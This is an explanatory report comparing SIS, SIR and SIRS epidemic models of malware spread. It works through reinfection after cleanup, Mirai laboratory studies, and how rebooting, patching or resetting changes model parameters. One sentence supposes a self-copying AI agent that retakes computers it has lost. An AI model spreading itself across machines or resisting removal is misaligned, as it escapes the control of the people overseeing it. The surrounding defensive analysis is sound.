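# Reinfection after cleanup and the choice between SIS and SIR malware models

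## What can happen to a computer after malware is removed

Malware is software that runs on a computer against the owner's interests. Some malware spreads by itself, with each infected machine searching for others and copying the malware onto them. Since about 1990, researchers have described this spread with the mathematics of infectious disease. They sort machines into groups, such as infected and not yet infected, and write equations for how fast machines move between them. The two usual models describe the spread of infection in the same way but differ in what can happen to a machine after the malware is gone. In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), the machine can immediately catch the same malware again, whereas in the SIR model (susceptible, infected, removed), it never can.

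Mirai is a family of malware that takes over internet-connected cameras, routers and video recorders, often by logging in with the factory password. If the owner of an infected home security camera reboots it, that usually clears Mirai, but the factory password still works and the next scan can find the camera again. If the owner installs new firmware that fixes the vulnerability, the camera keeps running and the same attack fails. The owner might also throw the camera away.

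Çetin, Gañán and colleagues interviewed customers of a European internet provider after Mirai infections for *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019). Of the 60 who remembered reading the provider's warning, 23 had reset a device, 22 had changed a password, one had updated firmware and one said they had thrown the device away.

Rebooting, patching and discarding all count as removals because they end the infection, but only the rebooted camera is a host (any single computer, device, server or running software agent that malware can infect) that the same malware can reinfect. A susceptible host may still have a low rate of infection. When Çetin and colleagues infected a vulnerable camera in their laboratory, rebooted it and put it back online, it stayed clean for the 48 hours they watched. Attackers tried to log in, but the device refused further attempts for 30 minutes after each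 failure.

### The equations

Let S be the share of hosts that are susceptible, I the share that are infected, and R the share removed from the process, so that S + I + R = 1. A patched camera and a discarded camera both count toward R because neither can catch the malware or spread it.

The SIS and SIR models both use two rates. The infection rate, β, is the number of new infections that one infected host causes per unit of time when every other host is susceptible. The removal rate, γ, is the rate at which infections end, and its inverse, 1/γ, is the mean length of an infection (Institute for Disease Modeling, *SI and SIS models*). The reproduction number, R0 = β/γ, is the number of new infections that one infected host causes in a fully susceptible population before its own infection ends. A third model, SIRS, also needs the return rate, ω, at which protected hosts become susceptible again.

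In the equations below, dS/dt means the speed at which the susceptible share is changing, and likewise for I and R.

| | SIS | SIR | SIRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| dS/dt | −βSI + γI | −βSI | −βSI + ωR |
| dI/dt | βSI − γI | βSI − γI | βSI − γI |
| dR/dt | (no R group) | γI | γI − ωR |

The term βSI is the rate of new infections. There are I infected hosts, and each would cause β infections per unit of time if all its targets were susceptible, but only a share S of them are. This assumes that every host can reach every other equally easily. The term γI is the rate of removals, and ωR is the rate at which hosts lose their protection.

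Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.5 per day and γ is 0.25 per day, so that an infection lasts four days on average and R0 is 2. If 10% of hosts are infected and the other 90% are susceptible, 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 4.5% of all hosts, become infected per day, and 2.5% are cleaned. The infected share grows by two percentage points a day in all three models, because the middle row of the table is the same for each. In SIS, the cleaned hosts rejoin the susceptible group, where each faces a force of infection of βI, here 5% per day, just like a host that has never had the malware. In SIR, they cannot be infected again. This difference affects the spread only as S changes. An SIS infection with R0 above 1 can settle at a steady share of hosts, called the endemic level, while an SIR outbreak always ends, having reached some final size.

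SIR and SIS are limiting cases of SIRS, in which protection lapses at rate ω. When ω is zero, protection never lapses and SIRS becomes SIR. When ω is very large, computers leave the removed group almost as soon as they enter it, so the model behaves like SIS.

Owners of the same camera will not all do the same thing, though, and a model can allow for that with one more quantity, the immunizing share q: the fraction of removals that leave the host protected. The equations become

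dS/dt = −βSI + (1 − q)γI + ωR

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = qγI − ωR

If the owners of 100 infected cameras reboot 60, patch 30 and discard 10, then q is 0.4. Setting q to 0 gives SIS, provided no hosts start in R. Setting it to 1 gives SIR when ω is zero and SIRS when it is not. Choosing between the named models therefore amounts to choosing values for q and ω, both of which someone could in principle measure. These two parameters don't cover an owner who throws a camera away and buys another of the same model, because the replacement is a new susceptible host. Modeling that requires extra terms for hosts entering and leaving the population, which epidemiologists call births and deaths.

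Symbols differ between papers. *Epidemics models in Networks* (Pereira, 2025) uses r0 for β/γ and reserves R0 for a version that also reflects the structure of the network. *On the Malware Front* (Kooij and van der Molen, 2012) uses δ for the removal rate and defines β per network link, so its β must be multiplied by a host's number of neighbors to match the β used here.

### Where the two assumptions came from

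The SIR model comes from work on human epidemics in the 1920s. In *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, Kermack and McKendrick (1927) studied why epidemics stop and found that one can die out while many susceptible people remain. Each infection leaves one fewer susceptible person, and below a threshold density of susceptible people, a patient is more likely to recover or die than to infect someone else. In the notation above, R0 × S equals 1 at this threshold.

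The argument depends on people who have had the disease staying out of the susceptible group, and Kermack and McKendrick stated this assumption openly. They wrote that the general problem was difficult, so they limited themselves to the case where "complete immunity is conferred by a single infection". Their word "removed" covered both recovery and death, which is why a model today can put a patched camera and a discarded one in the same compartment. They also treated the population as otherwise constant because an epidemic is short compared with a lifetime. When they compared their curve with plague deaths in Bombay in 1905–06, they listed its assumptions, including that every case ended in immunity or death, and said that none strictly held. MacTutor's *Contributions to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* lists a later paper in their series that deals with a mouse disease that confers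 only incomplete immunity.

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, assumed that a cleaned computer could be infected again when they applied the SIS model to computer viruses in 1991. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) later described the group's models. A system is either infected or not. Each day an infected system has some chance of passing the virus on, typically by floppy disk, and some chance that somebody notices the infection. After cleanup "it returns to the pool of uninfected systems". According to the paper, the models were "purposefully simple" to bring out the most important features of worldwide spread. The assumption of reinfection also suited the viruses of the day. Most incidents by then involved boot viruses, which infected a PC when it started up from an infected disk, and cleaning the PC did not by itself prevent another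 such disk from infecting it.

IBM's own records don't quite fit a strict reading of SIS. In *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, Kephart and White tracked virus incidents in a large, stable population of corporate PCs and concluded that its susceptibility had fallen measurably because of user education, anti-virus software and central reporting. The average incident shrank from 3.4 PCs, when those measures were just coming in, to 1.6 in 1991. An SIS model can represent this as a lower infection rate, β, for everyone. Kooij and van der Molen treat security measures this way, listing firewalls, better passwords and less vulnerable software among those that reduce the infection rate, and scheduled scans and clean reinstallation among those that speed up removal. But a lower β for everyone doesn't capture protection specific to hosts that have just been cleaned, which matters if owners patch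 mainly after an infection.

SIR came into malware research as attention turned to network worms, which spread between machines without anyone swapping a disk. *System Dynamic Model for Computer Virus Prevalence* (Abdelaz and Wahba, 2002), for instance, starts from SIR as the standard model. One of its examples is the worm that Robert Tappan Morris released in 1988, which used security holes to get into computers around the world in less than a day. SIR suits such a worm because closing a hole protects a host from it however often it attacks, and because an outbreak that brief may end before the protection lapses. The second point applies Kermack and McKendrick's argument about time to machines. Neither point supports using SIR for a host that somebody cleaned but left unpatched.

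The two conventions led to an early disagreement. The physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani had concluded that a computer virus can spread widely even from very low levels of infection. The epidemiologist Alun Lloyd and his co-author May reached somewhat different results. In eWeek's *Under the Microscope*, Lloyd pointed to the physicists' assumption that an infected node could be reinfected and go on spreading the virus. In a set of lecture slides, Lloyd bases the choice of model on whether immunity to the disease in question lasts for life or wanes.

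That fact has mostly gone unexamined for computers. Pereira remarks that SIS applies "equally well to computer viruses" but offers no malware data to support this. In *Adaptive Susceptibility and Heterogeneity in Contagion Models on Networks*, Pagliara and Leonard (2021) observe that modelers typically assume recovered hosts either return fully to their original susceptible state or become fully immune. They analyze a model in which a first infection changes how easily a host catches the next one. In *Fighting the Virus*, a book on disease models for cybersecurity, Mangel (2025) assumes that defenders can harden computers but that few stay invulnerable permanently. This points toward SIRS, but it is a premise rather than a finding, and it gives no value for ω.

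### Reinfection, failed removal and disappearance

Measuring these outcomes requires watching hosts after cleanup, but quite different events can produce the same record of "infected, then quiet, then infected again".

Reinfection is a new infection of a host after the earlier one was completely gone. In a failed removal, the malware survives the cleanup and resumes without a new attack. The host was in I the whole time, so the equations should treat this as a single infection that lasted longer than it seemed. Counting a failed removal as a reinfection makes γ too high and q too low, which makes the malware look more like an SIS case than it is.

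Reinfection and failed cleanup are hard to tell apart in practice. Kephart and White counted a recurrence after imperfect cleanup as part of the original incident, and admitted that it could be difficult to recognize one. Their example was an infected disk that the cleanup missed and that started a second round of infections some time later. The right label also depends on the unit of counting, because the missed disk is a failed cleanup for the organization but a reinfection for a PC that was properly cleaned and then exposed to the disk. Çetin and colleagues found another borderline case in laboratory tests. After a reboot, Mirai was no longer running on any device, but one device still had the malware file in storage.

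A host can also disappear from view. Researchers usually observe infections from outside, by recording the scans and connections that infected devices send out. A device that stops appearing in these records may be clean, unplugged, cut off by a broken connection, or infected but temporarily inactive, so its disappearance is weak evidence of removal. Çetin and colleagues assessed cleanup 14 days after the provider's notice, then watched for another 21 days. If a customer reappeared in that time, they treated the original infection as never having ended. This happened with 34 customers, 15% of the total. They counted reinfections in a separate group, using only sightings after the full 35 days. Because they tracked customers rather than devices, a second infected device in the same house would still look like a reinfection of the first.

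The rule guards against declaring hosts clean too soon, but it can distort estimates of infection and removal rates. It counts a camera that loses Mirai on Monday and catches it again on Wednesday as having one long infection. Among customers who received no warning, the median infection lasted 66 hours. If removals happened at a constant rate, as all the equations above assume, that median would imply a γ of about 0.25 per day and leave only about 3% of hosts infected after 14 days. In the study, 26% were still infected. Quick reinfections hidden by the rule may explain part of the gap. Real variation between devices probably explains another part, since some are switched off every night and others run for months.

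Of the 60 customers who remembered the warning, 22 said they had disconnected something. A disconnected camera is safe while it stays offline, but it becomes susceptible again if its owner plugs it back in unchanged. In the equations, the camera enters R without having been fixed and returns to S at rate ω.

### The order of the work

Someone choosing between SIS and SIR for a particular piece of malware should first find out how much the choice matters, because for some questions the two models give nearly the same answer and no further work is needed. Where the answers differ, the next step is to identify which cleanup methods people use and whether each one closes the security hole, which gives an expected value of q. That value can then be checked against counts of actual reinfections, provided the counts exclude failed removals and silent hosts. The counts need to be converted into rates,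 because "5% reinfected" means little without the length of the observation period and the force of infection during it.

The next step is to check the model against data from a real outbreak. The model may well fail this check. Märtens, Asghari and colleagues caution in *A Time-dependent SIS-model for Long-term Computer Worm Evolution* that plain SIS and SIR models often fail to capture how sophisticated worms behave. Only a model structure that has passed these steps is worth applying to a new case, such as computers that a self-copying AI agent has lost and might retake.

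## What the SIS and SIR models predict from the same rates

To make the models easy to compare, this report uses an illustrative infection rate β of 0.3 per day and removal rate γ of 0.1 per day throughout. An infection therefore lasts ten days on average, and R0 is 3. The SIS and SIR models predict the same start to an outbreak at these rates, but different outcomes. In SIS, the malware settles at 67% of hosts and stays there as long as the rates hold. In SIR, it infects 94% of hosts once each and then dies out.

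### How an outbreak starts

In both models, the infected share changes at the rate

dI/dt = (βS − γ)I

At the start almost every host is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the infected share grows at a rate of β − γ. Here that rate is 0.2 per day, which doubles the number of infected hosts every three and a half days. If γ is larger than β, the infected share shrinks from the first day. The threshold between growth and decline is therefore R0 = 1 in both models. What happens to a host after cleanup doesn't affect this threshold, because early in an outbreak nearly every attack reaches a host that has never had the malware.

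The two curves separate slowly. When 5% of hosts are infected, the infected share is growing at 18.5% per day in SIS and 17.7% in SIR. At 20% infected, the rates are 14% and 10%. Growth is slower in SIR because some attacks hit removed hosts.

An outbreak can also fail by chance, if the owner of the first infected host cleans it before it infects another. *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community* (Britton and Pardoux, 2018) treats the early outbreak as a branching process, in which each infected host infects others independently of the rest. With constant rates, an outbreak that starts from one infected host dies out early with probability 1/R0. At R0 = 3, this probability is 1/3 under either model, and it falls to 1/243 if the outbreak starts from five infected hosts.

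These results assume that every host can reach every other. On a network where malware spreads only between linked hosts, the threshold also depends on the links. In *Threshold Conditions for Arbitrary Cascade Models on Arbitrary Networks*, Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2012) summarize the network by λ1, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which hosts are linked. If every host has exactly d neighbors, λ1 is d. With β measured per link, the threshold is λ1β/γ = 1 for SIS, SIR and SIRS. In simulations on a map of internet routing with 3,995 nodes and on a synthetic contact network of about 1.6 million people in Portland, Oregon, outbreaks took off where the formula predicted. Varying how fast hosts lost protection in SIRS changed the number of infections but not the threshold.

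The agreement is less exact than this formula suggests. According to *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (2014), λ1β/γ = 1 is the threshold only in approximate calculations. With chance fully accounted for, the true threshold can be higher in either model, and the SIS threshold is never above the SIR one. A ring of hosts, each with two neighbors, is an extreme case. In *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* (2008), Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié found that the expected number of hosts an SIR outbreak eventually infects on a ring stays small however large the ring is, even when λ1β/γ is above 1. The infection can only move outward in two directions, and each front stops for good the first time a host fails to infect the next one. Under SIS, hosts behind the front become susceptible again, so the infection can also spread backward.

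### Where the outbreak ends up

Growth stops in both models when βS equals γ, which happens when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R0, or one third.

In SIS, every host that isn't susceptible is infected, so the other two thirds are infected at that point. New infections then balance removals, and the infected share stays at the endemic level, 1 − 1/R0, although individual hosts keep changing state. The force of infection is 0.3 × 0.67, or 0.2 per day, so a cleaned host stays clean for an average of five days. Since each infection lasts ten days, a host catches the same malware about 24 times a year.

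In SIR, some of the other two thirds have already recovered. The formula that Pereira derives for the peak, 1 − 1/R0 − ln(R0)/R0, gives 30% infected, which leaves 37% removed. After the peak, each infected host causes fewer than one new infection on average, but so many hosts are infected that another 27% of the population catches the malware before it is gone.

To find the final size of an SIR outbreak, divide the equation for S by S:

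(1/S) dS/dt = −βI

Because dR/dt = γI, the right-hand side equals −R0 dR/dt. Adding up both sides over the whole outbreak, with S starting near 1 and R at 0, gives ln S = −R0 × R at the end. No host is infected by then, so R is the final size z and S is 1 − z. Therefore

1 − z = exp(−R0 × z)

The right-hand side is the probability that a host escapes infection. If a share z of hosts is infected and each makes R0 attacks at random, a host receives R0 × z attacks on average and receives none with probability exp(−R0 × z). The equation has no simple algebraic solution, but solving it numerically for R0 = 3 gives z = 0.94.

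| R0 | SIS endemic level | SIR peak | SIR final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 0.4% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 6% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 30% | 94% |
| 5 | 80% | 48% | 99% |

The SIR final size is larger than the SIS endemic level in every row, but the final size counts hosts infected at any time during the outbreak, while the endemic level counts only those infected at one moment. Total time infected is a fairer comparison. At R0 = 3, the average host is infected for 9.4 days over an entire SIR outbreak, but for 243 days every year in SIS once the malware has reached its endemic level.

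Either model can predict whether new malware will take off and how many hosts it will reach in its first days. The choice between them matters for the height of the peak, and far more for anything after it.

### Protection for some hosts, for some time

Most real cleanup falls between the two models, and the general model from the previous section allows for this with the immunizing share q and the return rate ω. Its equation for I is the one that SIS and SIR share, and its protected share changes at the rate

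dR/dt = qγI − ωR

The endemic level, written i*, is the value of I at which nothing changes. Setting dI/dt to zero gives S = 1/R0, as before. Setting dR/dt to zero gives R = (qγ/ω)I. The three shares add up to 1, so

1/R0 + i* + (qγ/ω)i* = 1

and therefore

i* = (1 − 1/R0) / (1 + qγ/ω)

The numerator is the SIS endemic level, and the denominator reduces it according to how much protection cleanup provides. If half of removals protect the host (q = 0.5) and protection lasts 100 days on average (ω = 0.01 per day), then qγ/ω is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.01, or 5, and i* is 0.67/6, or 11%. Another 56% of hosts are protected and 33% are susceptible. The ratio is 5 because an infection lasts ten days on average and is followed by an average of 50 days of protection, since half the hosts get 100 days and half get none.

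The first wave infects about 40% of hosts at its peak, because few have any protection yet. The infected share then drops slightly below 11% before settling at that level.

The next table shows the endemic level for other values of q and ω, still with R0 = 3 and γ = 0.1 per day.

| Share of removals that protect (q) | Protection lasts 10 days | 100 days | 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 33% | 6% |
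| 50% | 44% | 11% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 33% | 6% | 0.7% |

Some values repeat because the endemic level depends only on q/ω, the average number of days of protection per removal. Protecting every cleaned host for 100 days has the same long-run effect as protecting one in ten for 1,000 days.

The formula agrees with the limiting cases described earlier. When q is zero, the denominator is 1 and the formula gives the SIS endemic level. A very large ω gives almost the same level. As ω approaches zero with q above zero, the denominator grows without limit and the endemic level falls toward zero.

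When ω is exactly zero, the formula doesn't apply because it divides by zero. Protected hosts then stay protected, and their share rises as long as any host is infected. That share can't exceed 100%, so the infection must die out for any q above zero, though this can take a long time. If only 1% of removals protect the host, the malware first climbs to nearly 67%, as in SIS. The infected share then shrinks at a rate of qγ, or 0.001 per day, halving about every 693 days, so a model with permanent protection can look like SIS for years.

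The outbreak is also larger than SIR predicts when only some removals protect a host permanently. With q = 0.5 and ω = 0, the equations predict that 83% of hosts end up protected. Since only half of removals protect a host, this takes about 166 infections per 100 hosts, compared with 94 in SIR.

Readers can try this in NetLogo's *Virus on a Network*, a free simulation that runs in a web browser. At each time step, infected computers try to infect their neighbors, and every so often they check themselves for the virus. A check can remove the virus, and a slider called "gain-resistance-chance" sets q, the probability that a recovered computer becomes resistant. Setting it to 0% gives SIS, and 100% gives SIR. Resistance never wears off in this model, so ω is zero, and studying temporary protection requires adding it to the code.

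### Patching hosts before the malware reaches them

Neither q nor ω affects the threshold so far, because both act only on hosts that have already had the malware. That changes if owners also patch hosts that have never been infected. Suppose they patch susceptible hosts at a rate μ, and this protection also lapses at rate ω. The equations for S and R become

dS/dt = −βSI + (1 − q)γI + ωR − μS

dR/dt = qγI + μS − ωR

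Before any malware arrives, I is zero and the population settles where patching balances lapses, at μS = ωR. The susceptible share is then ω/(ω + μ). An infected host can spread the malware only to that share of its targets, so an outbreak can start only if

R0 × ω/(ω + μ) > 1

With R0 = 3, ω = 0.01 and μ = 0.03 per day, the left-hand side is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, which is below 1, so no large outbreak can start. The lowest patching rate that prevents one is ω(R0 − 1), or 2% of susceptible hosts per day. If protection lasted only 10 days instead of 100, owners would have to patch 20% per day.

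Prakash and colleagues obtain the same factor for a network model in which hosts can gain protection without being infected first. They call the role of the return rate counterintuitive. Making protection last longer doesn't help prevent an outbreak from starting if hosts gain protection only by recovering from an infection, but it does help if owners also protect uninfected hosts.

If patching is too slow to prevent an outbreak, it still lowers the endemic level, which becomes

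i* = (1 − (1 + μ/ω)/R0) / (1 + qγ/ω)

With q = 0.5, patching 1% of susceptible hosts per day halves the endemic level from 11% to 5.6%.

The threshold assumes that patching has already reached its balance. If owners begin patching 3% of susceptible hosts per day when no host is protected, the susceptible share takes 55 days to fall below one third, even without malware. An outbreak that starts before then can still grow, and at first it doubles almost as fast as it would without patching.

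The effect of a one-time campaign with lasting protection is simpler to calculate. Britton and Pardoux derive a critical coverage of 1 − 1/R0, so at R0 = 3, protecting 67% of hosts beforehand prevents a large outbreak. The unprotected hosts benefit too, because most attacks hit protected hosts and fail. Protecting only half of the hosts lowers the reproduction number to 1.5. If the outbreak takes off, it infects 58% of the unprotected half, or 29% of all hosts, compared with 94% without protection.

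### How long the malware lasts

The equations treat the population as infinitely divisible, so they predict that an SIS infection above the threshold lasts forever. In a finite population, there is always some chance that every host will be clean at the same moment. Floyd, Kay and Shapiro (2011) point out in *A Covering-Graph Approach to Epidemics on SIS and SIS-like Networks* that SIS infections on a network therefore almost always die out eventually, unless some links pass the infection on with certainty. They also give examples of infections that stay at a very high level for a very long time before dying out.

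Britton and Pardoux calculate how that time depends on the number of hosts, N. Above the threshold, the time until an SIS infection disappears grows roughly as

exp(N × (ln R0 − 1 + 1/R0))

At R0 = 3, the expression in the inner brackets is 0.43, so every ten extra hosts multiply the time by about 75. For 100 hosts, the whole expression is about 6 × 10^18. The formula describes how the time grows and isn't a precise forecast in days, but even a large correction would leave the infection effectively permanent. Population size matters more close to the threshold. At R0 = 1.1, the whole expression is 1.6 for 100 hosts, about 80 for 1,000 and about 10^19 for 10,000, so the same malware could soon vanish from a small office but persist across a large company.

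An SIR outbreak ends much sooner than an SIS outbreak. At R0 = 3, the infected share grows at 0.2 per day early on and falls at about 0.08 per day near the end. By a rough calculation from these two rates, the outbreak lasts about four months among 1,000 hosts and about eight months among a million.

Ayalvadi Ganesh, Laurent Massoulié and Don Towsley studied SIS on networks with computer worms in mind. Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley (2005), in *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics*, proved that when λ1β/γ is below 1, the average lifetime of the infection is at most

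(ln N + 1) / (γ − λ1β)

For 1,000 well-connected hosts with a reproduction number of 0.75 and γ = 0.1 per day, that is 316 days, even if all of them are infected at the start. If every group of infected hosts up to a certain size has enough outward links per host for new infections to outpace removals, the infection's lifetime grows exponentially with that size. If every host is linked to every other, the conditions for a short and a long lifetime nearly meet, at essentially R0 = 1.

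Temporary protection can greatly shorten how long malware survives on some networks and barely affect it on others. *Analysis of the survival time of the SIRS process via expansion* (Friedrich, Göbel and colleagues, 2022) compares SIRS with SIS on a star, a network in which every outer host links only to one central host. In SIS, the infection can last exponentially long even at low infection rates, because infected outer hosts soon reinfect the central host after it is cleaned. In SIRS, the central host is protected for a while after cleanup, and the infection dies out unless that protection lapses before the last outer host is clean. The expected lifetime then grows no faster than about N^(ω/γ), apart from a logarithmic factor, whatever the infection rate. With ω = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, ten times as many outer hosts raise the main term by only about 26%.

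On networks where every large group of hosts has many links to the rest, Friedrich and colleagues found that SIRS infections last exponentially long, much as SIS infections do. Protecting a few central hosts can't cut such a network apart. An internet worm that scans addresses at random spreads over a network more like this than like a star, so temporary protection alone is unlikely to end the infection, although it lowers the endemic level.

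The way protection fades also matters. SIRS assumes that a protected host blocks every attack until its protection suddenly ends. Friedrich, Göbel and colleagues (2025), in *Gradually Declining Immunity Retains the Exponential Duration of Immunity-Free Diffusion*, replaced this with resistance that declines smoothly, while keeping average protection the same at each moment after recovery. On a star, the infection then lasted almost as long as with no protection at all, because repeated attacks on a partly resistant host are likely to succeed eventually. If resistance declines at 1% per day, a host blocks about 99% of attacks one day after cleanup. If it receives 300 attacks that day, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. Under SIRS with the same average protection, 99% of hosts would still block all 300. A defense that stops 99% of attacks is therefore much weaker against persistent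 malware than one that fully protects 99% of hosts, and the R group in the general model represents only full protection.

All the exponential lifetimes depend on constant rates. *Large population asymptotics for a multitype stochastic SIS epidemic model* (2021) describes a case where conditions switch at random between a state that favors the infection and one in which it only just replaces itself. The infection grows on average, but its expected lifetime does not grow exponentially with population size, because the infection can die out during a period in the less favorable state. For malware, such a period might follow a police operation against the attackers or a provider's decision to block a port.

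### Faster cleanup or cleanup that protects

Under SIS, a defender can lower the infection rate or clean hosts faster. Shortening the average infection from ten days to five lowers R0 from 3 to 1.5 and the endemic level from 67% to 33%. Shortening the average infection to less than 3.3 days brings R0 below 1 and ends the outbreak. Faster cleaning that doesn't reach this threshold saves little labor. At ten days per infection, defenders clean 10% of the infected 67% each day, or 6.7 hosts per 100. At five days, they clean 20% of the infected 33%, which is also 6.7 hosts per 100. Fewer hosts are infected at any time, but the average host still catches the malware about 24 times a year.

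If cleanup can protect hosts, a small amount of protection achieves the same reduction. Suppose defenders keep the ten-day average, but one cleanup in ten protects the host for 100 days. The endemic level again falls from 67% to 33%, and daily cleanups fall from 6.7 to 3.3 per 100 hosts. Protecting half of the cleaned hosts lowers the endemic level to 11% and daily cleanups to 1.1 per 100 hosts.

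Faster cleanup still helps when cleanup also protects hosts from reinfection. Halving the length of infections lowers the endemic level from that 11% to 3%, while extending protection to all cleaned hosts lowers it to 6%. Faster cleanup has the larger effect here because it reduces R0 and moves infected hosts into the protected group sooner. Of the two changes, only faster cleanup can stop a new outbreak from starting, since q has no effect on the threshold.

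Under SIR, every removal protects the host permanently, so the defender only has to limit a single wave. Halving the length of infections reduces the final size from 94% to 58%, and patching ahead of the malware reduces it further. No infected hosts remain after the wave, so a defender who plans on this basis would budget for 94 cleanups per 100 hosts. If owners only reboot their devices and the malware behaves as in SIS, the endemic level requires 6.7 cleanups per 100 hosts every day, and that budget lasts two weeks.

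## What each way of cleaning a host leaves behind

Removing the malware cleans a host, but keeping it clean also requires closing the route the malware came in by, such as a default password or a software flaw. Most of the usual actions do only one of the two steps.

Spyridopoulos, Maraslis and colleagues, in *A Game Theoretical Method for Cost-Benefit Analysis of Malware Dissemination Prevention*, built a model around this distinction. In their model, a removal tool returns an infected host to the susceptible group. A patch protects a susceptible host but leaves the malware running on an infected one. Only the two together make an infected host immune. If defenders use the removal tool alone at rate r and combine it with the patch at rate λ, the removal rate γ is r + λ, and the immunizing share is

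q = λ / (r + λ)

In one example, r is 2 and λ is 1, so q is 1/3. In another, λ is raised to 15, which raises q to 88%. The model also assumes that an immune host stays immune (ω = 0), but many real protections can be lost.

The table classifies nine common actions by the same reasoning. The arrows show how a host moves between the susceptible (S), infected (I) and removed (R) groups, and "stays I" means the cleanup failed.

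| Action | Infection gone? | Entry route closed? | Can the protection be undone? | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reboot | Yes, if the malware is only in memory | No | There is none, and a reboot can erase earlier temporary blocks | I → S, or stays I |
| Factory reset | Usually | Rarely; it often restores a default password | It erases the owner's earlier changes | I → S; R → S on a protected host |
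| Restoring an image or snapshot | Yes, if the copy predates the infection | Only if the copy includes the fix | Yes, by restoring an older copy | I → S, I → R or stays I |
| Antivirus removal | Yes, if the tool finds every part | No | There is usually none | I → S, or stays I |
| Patching | Not by itself | Yes, for that flaw | Yes, by a reset or rollback to old software | S → R; I → R if the malware also goes |
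| Changing credentials | No | Yes, if the malware came in by password | Yes, by a factory reset | S → R; I → R if the malware also goes |
| Closing exposed ports | No | Yes, for attacks through those ports | Yes, by a settings change and sometimes a restart | S → R; I → R if the malware also goes |
| Disconnecting | Only if cutting the power clears it | While the host is offline | Yes, by reconnecting | I → R, then back to S or I |
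| Replacing | Yes, the old host is gone | Depends on the new device | Depends on the new device | I leaves; a new S or R host arrives |

### Why a reboot clears Mirai but not the password

Mirai runs in a device's working memory, which, unlike its storage, empties when the power goes off. *Hey, you, keep away from my device* (Cao, Guan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the attackers' server copies the program onto the device, starts it and then deletes the file, so a reboot erases the only copy left. The password is part of the device's stored software or settings, so it is unchanged after the reboot.

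Cao and colleagues examined a Dahua video recorder whose owner could do very little except reboot it. It had six network ports open by default and an administrator account with no password. Its read-only storage prevented Mirai from installing itself permanently, but also prevented the owner from setting a password. The recorder couldn't take new firmware either. For this device, q is zero unless somebody changes the network around it.

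A reboot ends the infection, so the removal rate γ for such a device depends on how often it restarts. Mirai lowers γ by switching off the timer that restarts the device when it freezes. It also kills rival malware and closes several ports that rivals would use. In a model of one of those rivals, a takeover by Mirai would therefore count as a removal, with protection that lasts until the next reboot.

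Cao and colleagues proposed using this trick to protect the owner. The customer reboots the recorder at a time agreed with the manufacturer, whose server immediately logs in through the same weakness and installs a program that removes Mirai and closes the ports. The program maintains contact with the server, which reinstalls it if the contact breaks, for instance because the recorder has restarted. The recorder still loses its protection at every restart, but should regain it quickly. The scheme depends on the manufacturer reaching the recorder before an attacker does.

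### How quickly seven devices caught Mirai again

Çetin and colleagues measured how quickly devices are reinfected after a reboot. They took seven vulnerable devices in their default state, with open ports and factory passwords: a camera, a printer, a home router, a satellite TV receiver and three network storage units. They infected the devices with a copy of Mirai that one of their decoy systems had captured, connected them to the public internet and waited for malicious traffic. They then rebooted the devices, which stopped Mirai on all seven.

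The researchers then put the rebooted devices back online and timed how long each took to catch an infection from the internet. They repeated the procedure three times per device.

| Device | Mean time to reinfection |
|---|---|
| Router | 1 min 50 s |
| Satellite TV receiver | 5 min 35 s |
| Storage unit 1 | 14 min 35 s |
| Printer | 19 min |
| Storage unit 3 | 37 min 47 s |
| Storage unit 2 | 47 min 9 s |
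| Camera | No infection in 48 hours |

The paper's text gives the number of devices reinfected within an hour as five of six, but its table lists six of seven. The table is more likely to be right because it names each device and matches the equipment description.

The six reinfected devices stayed clean for an average of 21 minutes. With only three runs per device, chance could explain some of the differences between them. Still, even the device that stayed clean longest was reinfected before many owners would have found out how to change its password.

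The camera stayed clean because its login service locks for 30 minutes after each wrong password. Mirai guesses from a built-in list, which had 62 username and password pairs in the version Cao and colleagues studied. If the camera accepted one guess every half hour and each pair was equally likely, a correct guess would take 31 hours on average, and the camera would have about a one in five chance of staying clean for 48 hours. The camera remains susceptible even if attempts during the lockout restart the 30 minutes, though it might then stay clean much longer.

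The models assume that the force of infection, βI, doubles when twice as many infected hosts are scanning. The lockout breaks this assumption because the camera accepts no more than one wrong guess per half hour, however many attackers there are. Çetin and colleagues thought that Mirai's heavy scanning helped to keep the camera locked.

The devices in this test were connected directly to the internet with their ports exposed. A home camera may be behind a router that blocks incoming connections, which is one possible reason few customers in the same study were reinfected with Mirai.

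### Closing the way in

Changing the password closes Mirai's usual way in, but malware already in memory keeps running until the device restarts. The order matters because attackers return quickly. The warning that Çetin and colleagues helped the provider write told customers to change the password and then restart. The provider's older warning told them to reset everything to factory settings and then change the passwords, which leaves a gap before the new passwords are set. Customers whose connection the provider had quarantined were probably safe during that gap, but an owner who followed the same steps on an open connection might not be.

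A new password also doesn't help much if attackers can steal it. In April 2026, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had repaired TP-Link routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked. The hackers had used known software flaws to steal the routers' login details. Unless somebody also fixed those flaws, the hackers could presumably steal the new password the same way.

Patching removes a flaw for as long as the patched software stays in place, but it does not necessarily remove malware that got in earlier, as in the model by Spyridopoulos and colleagues. This hardly matters if the malware is only in memory, because installing new firmware normally restarts the device, which clears memory. Malware in storage can survive the update, so the host may stay infected even though no new attack could infect it.

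Closing a port on a device stops attacks through that port. Closing it on the home router protects every device behind the router from such attacks from the internet, but not from an infected device in the same house. The provider's improved warning therefore asked customers to factory reset their router, which closed all its open ports and turned off two features that expose home devices to the internet. The reset can protect a camera even if nobody changes anything on the camera itself.

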